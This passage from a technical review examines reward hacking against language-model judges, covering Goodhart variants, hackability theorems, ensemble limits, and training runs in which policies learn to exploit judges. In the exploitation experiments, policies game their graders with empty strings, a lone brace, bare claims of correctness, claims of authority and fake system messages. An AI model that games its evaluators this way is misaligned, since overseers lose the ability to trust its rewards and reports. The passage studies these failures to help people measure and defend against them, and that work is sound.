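If bad outputs start at 1% and score just 0.1 more than good ones, their share depends heavily on the penalty:

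| β | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.04 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

Even a policy that writes only the bad outputs has a KL divergence of just log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the starting policy, which is less than that of best-of-1,000 sampling.

Checking the judge against experts beforehand may not reveal the problem. If 1% of starting outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If only one in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Correcting only some of the judge's errors can also fail. Suppose the bad 1% consists of 50 different worthless patterns, and the experts' labels correct the judge on 49 of them. At β = 0.01, the remaining pattern still makes up about 82% of the optimised policy's output.

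Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss, relative to training on true utility. Up to a constant that depends on β, the bound is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labelled outputs, multiplied by a coverage factor. The coverage factor is roughly the largest multiple by which optimisation can raise any output's probability over its share of the labelled sample. For a pattern that starts at 1%, this factor can reach 100. High agreement between the judge and experts on old outputs therefore guarantees little about new ones, unless the policy stays close to the outputs experts have checked.

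### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four types by mechanism, and its names for the types are now common in the field.

- *Regressional*: the surrogate is utility plus some error, and selecting for a high score also selects for error. The best-of-16 example is a pure case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. It considers this the easiest kind to deal with, since anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the score.
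- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to unusual outputs, where the relation between surrogate and utility no longer holds. The claim about specialists is an example. Typical outputs give no warning of it.
- *Causal*: the surrogate and utility go together only because something else affects both. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
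- *Adversarial*: the policy actively manipulates the surrogate. Gao's team thought their models in 2022 were too weak for this and warned that their measured curves might not hold for stronger ones.

The categories are informal and can overlap. For example, an answer padded to ten times the usual length is a causal failure and probably also an extremal one. Language-model judges are particularly vulnerable to adversarial failures because they read the policy's replies, which can include claims or instructions meant for the judge.

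### When a surrogate cannot be hacked

Is there a surrogate for which none of this can happen? In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, it would have to be unhackable, so that no gain in surrogate reward ever comes with a loss of true utility. Ranking every reply correctly is not enough:

| Reply | True utility | Surrogate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 |

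One policy always writes the fair reply, which has a utility of 0.5 and a reward of 0.8. Another writes the excellent reply 70% of the time and the harmful one 30% of the time, so its expected utility and expected reward are both 0.7. The first policy therefore scores higher on the surrogate reward despite having lower true utility, even though the judge ranked all three replies correctly.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. If a policy can be any distribution over actions, an unhackable surrogate must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as true utility does. For replies to a single prompt, the second option means the surrogate equals true utility up to a positive scaling factor and an added constant. Considering only policies with nearly the highest reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help.

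With a finite list of policies, such as a few saved versions of a model, useful unhackable surrogates usually exist. According to the original theorem, they always exist if at least two policies on the list behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring instead that the policies' behaviours, as points in space, do not all lie on one line. The behaviours of two policies always lie on one line, and a surrogate that distinguishes them can only rank them as true utility does or in the opposite order.

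It is easy to read too much into the impossibility result. It assumes nothing about how training searches for policies, so a surrogate counts as hackable even if no training run would ever reach the policies that make it so. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes could solve climate change. The dishwashing reward would undervalue that policy, but this hardly makes the reward dangerous.

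### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* has a weaker requirement, which is that the surrogate reward and true utility have a positive correlation r on the starting policy's outputs. It then gives a lower limit on the change in utility. With both changes measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's outputs:

change in utility ≥ (1/r) · [ change in surrogate reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

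The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over outputs y from the new policy π, where π₀ is the original policy. If the new policy always writes an output that the original policy wrote 1% of the time, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99.

In the example of the judge that is right 99% of the time, r is 0.97. The bound separates the two policies that the reward could not:

| Policy | Reward | χ² | Lower limit on change in utility | Actual change |
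|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 100% | 4 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Always claims that specialists agree | 100% | 99 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The last two columns are in ordinary units of utility. The difference comes entirely from how far each policy moved, because correct answers were already 20 times as common as the claim.

The bound can also be well below the actual gain. In the benign example with normal distributions, r is 0.71. Best-of-4 raises utility by 0.73, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.32. Best-of-16 raises utility by 1.25, but the bound guarantees only that utility falls by no more than 0.20.

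The main practical difficulty is estimating the correlation r. If a developer labels 100 starting outputs and none contains a claim about specialists, the estimate is exactly 1. The penalty term then disappears, and the bound wrongly implies that utility will rise in step with the reward. Developers therefore still need to find rare errors.

It does offer a reason to penalise χ² instead of KL divergence. For an output that becomes 100 times as likely, the logarithm in the KL divergence is 4.6, while the corresponding term in χ² is 99. In the paper's language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for true utility. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27.

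For agents that act over many steps, the paper proves that penalising changes in individual actions generally can't guarantee an improvement. In its simulation of diabetes care, slightly reducing each insulin dose eventually leads to dangerous blood sugar levels. The penalty has to apply instead to the situations the policy reaches.

### Averaging several judges

A developer might hope to cancel out errors by averaging several judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ:

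variance of the average error = σ² · [ 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J ]

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ². A panel of J judges is as informative as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size is less informative than two. The nine frontier judges that together were about as informative as two independent judges would have a ρ of about 0.44.

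In the best-of-16 example, with each judge's error as variable as utility, the effect is:

| Judges | Utility of the chosen reply |
|---|---|
| One | 1.25 |
| Five, with ρ = 0.5 | 1.40 |
| Any number, with ρ = 0.5 | At most 1.44 |
| Five, with independent errors | 1.61 |
| A perfect judge | 1.77 |

The judges' disagreement doesn't show how much error they share. If all five overrate confident replies by the same amount, that error causes no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab show that the scores alone can never determine this shared error, because adding any amount to a reply's true utility and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Unanimous praise for a confident reply is therefore equally consistent with the reply being good and with all the judges overrating confidence.

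Detecting shared error therefore takes outside evidence, and a stronger judge provides only some of it. Its random errors look exactly like an error that the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must therefore have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

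If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the panel's average error has variance v, then when the panel chooses among K replies, the chosen reply's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average. This leaves aside any error common to every reply to the prompt. With v = 0.6, the bound is 1.8 for 16 replies and 2.9 for a thousand, so it grows slowly with K. The assumption about tails may fail if the panel shares a taste that rarely affects the scores of ordinary replies but raises them a lot when it does.

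In a test with real judges, a panel of five chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The answers came from a model with 360 million parameters that was right only 3% of the time. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate data, a difference that could be chance. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. The panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

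The bound on selection assumes that the errors keep the same statistical behaviour as the search proceeds. Afrin and Shihab say that this assumption can fail when a policy trains against the panel. Training plausibly favours the errors that the judges share, because an output that exploits one of five judges gains a fifth of the extra reward that it would gain by exploiting all five. The correlation between the judges' errors on the starting policy's outputs would then understate the correlation on the trained policy's outputs.

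## Tests of judges before any training

Before training a policy against a judge, a developer can test the judge on a fixed set of outputs that people or a program have already labeled for quality, and compare the judge's scores with those labels. Static tests like this cost far less than a training run, and most published error rates for judges come from them.

### Measuring agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the label. It can make a poor judge look good when most outputs have the same label. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is then 90% accurate. A judge that accepts all the right answers and half of the wrong ones is 95% accurate, even though its false-positive rate is 50%.

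*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the judge would reach by accepting the same share of answers at random. For the judge that accepts everything, this is 90%, so kappa is 0. The second judge accepts 95 answers, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, and kappa is 0.09/0.14 ≈ 0.64.

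Neither measure shows which way a judge errs. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another test, a trained reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these rates would give similar accuracies of 75% and 79%. But in training, the first would reward a third of the policy's wrong answers, while the second would withhold reward from about two in five right ones.

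Raising the cut-off on a judge's graded scores rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. The *ROC curve* plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every cut-off, and AUC is the area under it. Because AUC covers the whole curve, two judges with the same AUC can differ a lot near zero false positives. That region matters for best-of-n with a large n, which depends on the few highest scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the curve in this region limits the accuracy achievable with an imperfect verifier.

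### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

Many tests of graded scores report a correlation across all prompts and replies. That number can be high even if the judge always picks the wrong reply:

| Prompt | Reply | True utility | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does water boil? | A | 9 | 8 |
| At what temperature does water boil? | B | 8 | 9 |
| My father hit his head | C | 3 | 2 |
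| My father hit his head | D | 2 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.95 because the judge scores replies to the easy prompt high and replies to the hard prompt low. But within each prompt, it scores the worse reply higher. Picking the reply with the higher score gives an average utility of 5, compared with 5.5 for a random choice and 6 for a perfect one. GRPO would also push the policy in the wrong direction, since it only compares replies to the same prompt.

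Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data. He took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and four replies to each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote three of the replies, one of them under different instructions, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored every reply. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring reply captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would achieve over random choice. It found the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

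Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but these differences don't help choose between replies to the same prompt. If scores were normally distributed and never tied, the share of the gain captured would equal the correlation within prompts, which was 27%. The judge captured 21%. Its frequent ties may explain some of that difference, but most of the lost gain comes from weak ranking.

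Including bad replies in the test also makes it easy to overrate the judge. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose to 67%, but the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary replies apart.

The reference scores are a weak point. Landesberg took them from an earlier data release, and they appear to be the GPT-5 scores from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). If so, he compared GPT-5 with itself, and random variation in the reference scores explains part of the disagreement. But he found a similar pattern on 512 mathematics problems with known answers, where the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and selection captured about 30% of the possible gain.

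Better judges capture much more of the gain. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 captured 69% and Llama-3.3-70B captured 19%. For all five judges tested, though, the correlation was lower within prompts than overall. A pilot with only 24 prompts came closest to what GRPO does, because one model wrote all four replies to each prompt under the same instructions. The overall correlation there was 0.70, but selection captured just 2.2% of the gain, a figure that is very uncertain with so few prompts.

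### Order, length and a judge's own outputs

A judge that compares two replies may favour the one it reads first. Landesberg cites studies that document this *order bias* but didn't measure it. If a training program randomises the order, the bias helps and hurts each reply equally often, so it becomes noise. Length bias is harder to deal with because length is a property of the reply itself, which randomising the order doesn't change.

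The evidence on *length bias* is mixed. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano, a small judge, to rank five systems by the average quality of their replies. Correcting for reply length raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, which suggests that the judge gave long replies too much credit. The correction also slightly increased the error in the estimated averages. In the best-of-n study, however, length did not systematically bias GPT-5's errors. The results may differ because the judges differ, so a result for one judge is weak evidence about another.

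Landesberg and Narayan also report one measurement of *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs. GPT-4o-mini judged programs it had written, and unit tests provided the true results. Even after a correction based on labelled examples, its scores were too high by 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this error to self-preference, but a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may also misread it when judging. Either would be a problem for a developer who wants to use the same model as policy and judge.

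### Empty and formulaic answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges would accept answers with no content. Some of the ten probes were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judges were given the reference answer, so they only had to notice that the output didn't contain it.

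The team also measured how well the judges agreed with people on 500 real answers, and their accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of reference-reading judges with human labels:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Probes accepted, average | Probes accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
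| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | – | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

(The worst case is one probe on one of five question sets. The people were the researchers themselves.)

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o judged real answers almost equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty ones. It also accepted far more empty answers than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was worse at judging real answers. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well reject the same empty answers.

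Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot in mathematics. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of the probes fell from 87.6% to zero. A strong model that sees the question may solve it and compare its own answer, instead of the policy's, with the reference. On general questions, acceptance fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. The judge also often needs to see a general question to assess the answer.

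Letting the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the larger Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller one. Zhao's team got better results by adding 20,000 answers, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled wrong, to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the probes, and its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.90.

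Ten probes can't cover everything a policy might write. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short outputs among the tokens a judge was likely to produce. The outputs it found pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi call this an upper bound, since adding tokens that were more realistic to answers worked 27.5–58% of the time on Llama-based judges and at most 23% of the time on judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

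### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Public benchmarks rank reward models and judges by accuracy, and developers can use the rankings to choose one to provide rewards in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, built from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model must pick the one good reply out of four. The team evaluated more than 100 reward models and judges and found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling.

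For reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores were useful but not enough to choose a reward model. The top-ranked reward model wasn't always the best choice, because the policy could end up much worse if the two came from different model lineages. It makes sense that the benchmark predicts best-of-n results better, because best-of-n only selects among outputs the starting policy already produces.

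*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, also found that a reward model with a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always lead to a better chat model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores tended to rise because the policy's outputs got longer. With 72 billion parameters, output length was much more stable.

*R-Align* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and each then supervised the training of a policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. One pair of judges can't show how common this is, but it shows that judges with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different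 quality.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Across several reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and later results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. All these coefficients match multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the ranking included only six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

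### Correcting the average with a few labels

If labels are expensive, a developer can label a small sample and use it to correct the judge's scores on the rest. Landesberg and Narayan did this with *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. For example, if labelled replies that the judge scored 80 have an average true value of 62, the curve might map 80 to 62.

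They tested the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the gold-standard judge. Calibration reduced the typical error in a system's estimated average from 0.083 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without calibration, the nominal 95% confidence intervals missed the gold-standard average in all 50 repeated runs, because scoring more replies narrows an interval without removing the judge's bias. With calibration and an allowance for its uncertainty, about 95% of the intervals contained the gold-standard average.

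The calibration curve came from one system's replies and transferred well to three other systems, but it failed on the fifth, which was told to write confusing, unhelpful replies. That system's calibrated average was 0.31 too high. Landesberg and Narayan detected this by labelling some of its replies, and they recommend checking every new system with 50 to 200 labels. If the errors on individual replies had a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 labels would give a standard error of 0.03. An overall error of 0.31 would then be obvious, but one of 0.03 could easily go unnoticed.

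Calibration can also fail when the share of good outputs changes, as it should during successful training. In a separate test on pairwise preferences, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve to data in which 30% of the labels were positive, then applied it to data in which about 51% were. The estimate was 0.14 too low. An older correction uses the judge's error rates instead:

true share of right answers = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / (share of right answers accepted − false-positive rate)

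If a judge accepts 84% of right answers, 34% of wrong ones and 60% of a new set, the estimated share of right answers in that set is (0.60 − 0.34)/(0.84 − 0.34) = 52%. This method had almost no bias when the share of positive labels changed, but its estimates were noisier when the share stayed the same. It also assumes fixed error rates, and these will change if the policy learns to write the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

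Like Platt scaling, isotonic calibration can't reverse the order of two replies. When Landesberg applied it to five judges, the share of the possible gain that selection captured fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average.

### Outputs missing from a fixed test

None of these static tests use outputs that a policy has optimised against the judge, so they can miss a rare output, such as a stock phrase, that training would make common because the judge accepts it. A judge's error rate can also change as the policy improves, as it did for the judge that caught far fewer of the strong models' mistakes. Gupta and Joshi think static tests may understate how often a policy will find errors it can exploit, but they note that no one has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

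## Training against a judge while the answer key is hidden

On questions whose answers a program can check, an experimenter can track both the judge's scores and true utility. The experimenter trains the policy only on the judge's scores and uses the hidden answer key to grade the policy's answers during training, preferably on questions the policy never trained on. If the judge accepts a growing share of the answers but the share that is correct does not rise, the policy is exploiting the judge.

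This design tests the judge on outputs that a policy produces after hundreds of updates against that judge, which a fixed test can't do. It also allows a control run in which the answer key supplies the reward. Without that control, flat accuracy might only mean that the training was too short or the policy too small to learn anything.

### A more accurate verifier and a weaker policy

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to fix a fault in rule-based checkers. These checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject right answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference has "3 hours". On average they rejected 14% of right answers, and a larger share when a stronger model had written them. The team therefore sent every answer that the rules rejected to a judge that read the reference answer.

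They used this combination to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks. Training with rules alone raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 55.0%. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter general reasoning model as the judge raised it to 57.3%.

The team then fine-tuned that model as a judge, and it improved on the usual measures. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But the policy learned to write strings without content that the tuned judge accepted, and even its best checkpoint reached only 55.6%. Checks with GPT-4o, which could read the reference answers, showed the gap between the judge's reward and the true one.

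The comparison is imperfect because the tuned judge also saw the question and the untuned one did not. Zhao and colleagues had found that showing a judge the question can make it accept more empty answers. Still, the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues got better results with a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. A policy trained with it showed no sign of reward hacking.

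### Twelve judge–policy pairs without a reference

Wang trained two policies against judges that could not see the reference answer. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each of the eight judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read the problem and solution and answered Yes or No without reasoning first. Wang tested twelve judge–policy pairs, with two to four training runs each and no KL penalty.

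One of these pairs combined the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Before training, the policy answered 33% of 200 held-out problems correctly, and the judge accepted 57% of its answers. After 150 steps, the policy answered only 25% correctly, but the judge accepted 91%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must also have accepted at least 66 of every 75 wrong answers, or 88%.

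Other pairs ranged from a near-total collapse to no change in accuracy:

| Judge | Policy | Held-out answers accepted | Held-out answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
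| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Across the twelve pairs, the largest gain in average held-out accuracy at any point in training was 0.037. This is about one standard error for 200 problems, and it was the best result from more than twenty checks.

With true labels as the reward, the same recipe raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096, on 500 problems). So the recipe could improve this policy, but the judges' rewards did not detectably do so. However, the difference between 0.054 and 0.037 is small, and the control had only two runs. The smaller policy gained just 0.022 from true labels, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. Its losses can be, because its accuracy was 32% after training on true labels and 2% after training with the worst judge.

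These are cases of reward hacking without overoptimisation, since true utility never clearly rose before it fell. A developer who looked only at the training samples would have thought it did rise. In the pair with the 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on those samples climbed from 24% to 39% within 40 steps.

Wang traced that climb to random sampling. The policy sampled its tokens at random during training, while the held-out test always took the most likely token. Training concentrated the random samples on answers that were already most likely under the policy, which made those samples more accurate. At step 50, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 13 points for random samples but only 0.4 points for the most likely answers. A developer could get much the same benefit by sampling less randomly from the untrained policy. The early climb also appeared in training with true labels,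 so it is not a sign of hacking either.

The wrong answers these judges accepted were ordinary solutions with a mistake, like the one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. In a sample of 220, the first error was most often a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and a quarter of the answers contained an arithmetic error. In all but one of the pairs, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain why the judges accepted them.

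### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Preventing this might only require a better judge, or it might require a judge that is better *than the policy*. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the same judge to train increasingly capable policies.

Kenton and colleagues, whose debate experiment included a judge-only baseline, argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They found that weakening the judge further sped up the hacking. But this lowers both the judge's absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy, so either could explain the result. Separating the two explanations requires comparing pairs of judges and policies in which one of these changes without the other.

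Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC on the policy's answers before training, and the gap by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, both as log odds:

gap = log [ AUC / (1 − AUC) ] − log [ accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ]

For the 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, the judge's AUC is 0.844 and the policy's accuracy is 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, the values are 0.873 and 0.61, and the gap is about 1.5. The first judge has the lower AUC but the larger gap. If a larger gap means that a policy takes longer to fool its judge, the first policy should take at least as long as the second.

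The change was much faster in the first pair. Wang tracked how far each judge's false-positive rate had moved from its starting value towards 100%. In the first pair, the rate was half-way there by about step 26 and ended about 80% of the way there. In the second, it took about 90 steps to get half-way and ended at about 40%. A second comparison, also chosen before the runs, gave a result in the same direction.

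That favours judge quality, but the evidence from all twelve pairs is weaker. The final hacking level had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

The twelve pairs can't settle the question because they include only two policies. Within a policy, the second term in the formula is nearly constant, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges in the same order. The two explanations differ only in comparisons between policies, and two policies allow only one such comparison. The pairs also share judges, so they provide less information than twelve separate experiments would.

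There is also almost no evidence on the most important case, a judge weaker than its policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was barely weaker, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems compared with the policy's 61%. By the end it accepted nearly every wrong answer, but so did the larger judge that Wang compared it with, which left almost no room for the smaller judge to do worse. A proper test would need policies of many sizes, including several that are clearly stronger than the judge.

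Under either explanation, developers can't choose a judge by size alone. The larger judge in each model family was harder to exploit, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final shift towards accepting everything was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2. AUC isn't a reliable general guide either, because Huang's team fine-tuned a judge and found that it became more accurate but easier to exploit.

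### Exposure: the flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy can only exploit the ones it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a number that a developer can calculate before training. The *exposure* of a pattern is the number of rewards it will earn per training step at the start:

exposure = answers per step × policy's rate of writing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it

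If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 1% of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts those 80% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 2.0. If the judge always accepts a pattern but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 answers, the exposure is about 0.03.

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and seven judges that read the reference answer. The 14 patterns included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. Before each run, they measured how often the policy wrote each pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

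The policy almost never wrote any of these patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 answers contained one, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. They varied which patterns got the larger shares.

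In 12 of the 33 planted runs, the policy went on to exploit a pattern. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest writing rate in 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest writing rate.

A smaller experiment, with only two planted patterns per run, shows why both factors matter:

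| Judge and run | Pattern | Policy's rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, run A | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, run A | Bare claim of correctness | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, run B | Bare claim of correctness | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, run B | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

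In run A, the pattern the judge accepted less often won because the policy wrote it far more often. In run B, the rarer pattern won because the judge accepted it three times as often. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs of this kind.

Exposure also roughly predicted when a pattern would take off. In the main runs, a pattern took off after it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to take-off. The fitted rule puts take-off at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and about step 68 for an exposure of 4, with an error of up to a factor of two either way. Every run used 256 answers per step, so nobody has checked whether larger batches lead to earlier take-off in the same way.

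Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. Once most responses in a group use the same pattern, using it no longer earns an advantage over the others, and a pattern with a higher false-positive rate can replace it, as happened in several runs. When the team blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding it, the policy still learned to exploit another. Predictions made in advance correctly identified the new pattern in three of four such runs.

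#### Hard prompts

Exploitation happened only on hard prompts, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation.

GRPO's scaling of advantages explains much of this, because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the rest of its group fails. On hard prompts, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers, and an accepted trick got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts, they accepted nearly two thirds, and an accepted trick got 0.7 to 0.8. A trick can also lower the expected reward. If a judge accepts 65% of ordinary answers and 61% of answers that consist of a brace, training discourages writing a brace.

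(The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the whole story.)

Developers often choose hard prompts because a policy learns little from questions it can already answer. But hard prompts also increase the reward a policy can gain from a judge's mistakes.

#### What the planting leaves open

The runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore gives evidence about which of several available tricks a policy will pick up first, but much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary policy would ever pick one up. Extrapolating the timing rule down to an exposure of 0.03 gives a wait of more than 10,000 steps, but this is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the rule.

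Planting was also heavy in the main runs, where the 14 patterns together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The two-pattern runs reduced this to 3–3.8%. The method also needs a list of patterns to look for, and a stronger policy might find one that isn't on it.

Within those limits, exposure accounts for what Huang's team saw. Lyu and colleagues reran their two judges on the same starting policies. The tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally). But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, against 13% for the untuned judge. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the tuned judge in all three runs and the untuned judge in one.

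Some newer models still have the flaw. Of two Qwen judges released in 2026, one accepted "{" on 85% of problems, while the other accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

### Ordinary mistakes and strange strings

In Wang's experiments, the judges' false-positive rates climbed quickly in most pairs without any planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only when they planted patterns. The reference answer is probably the main reason for this difference.

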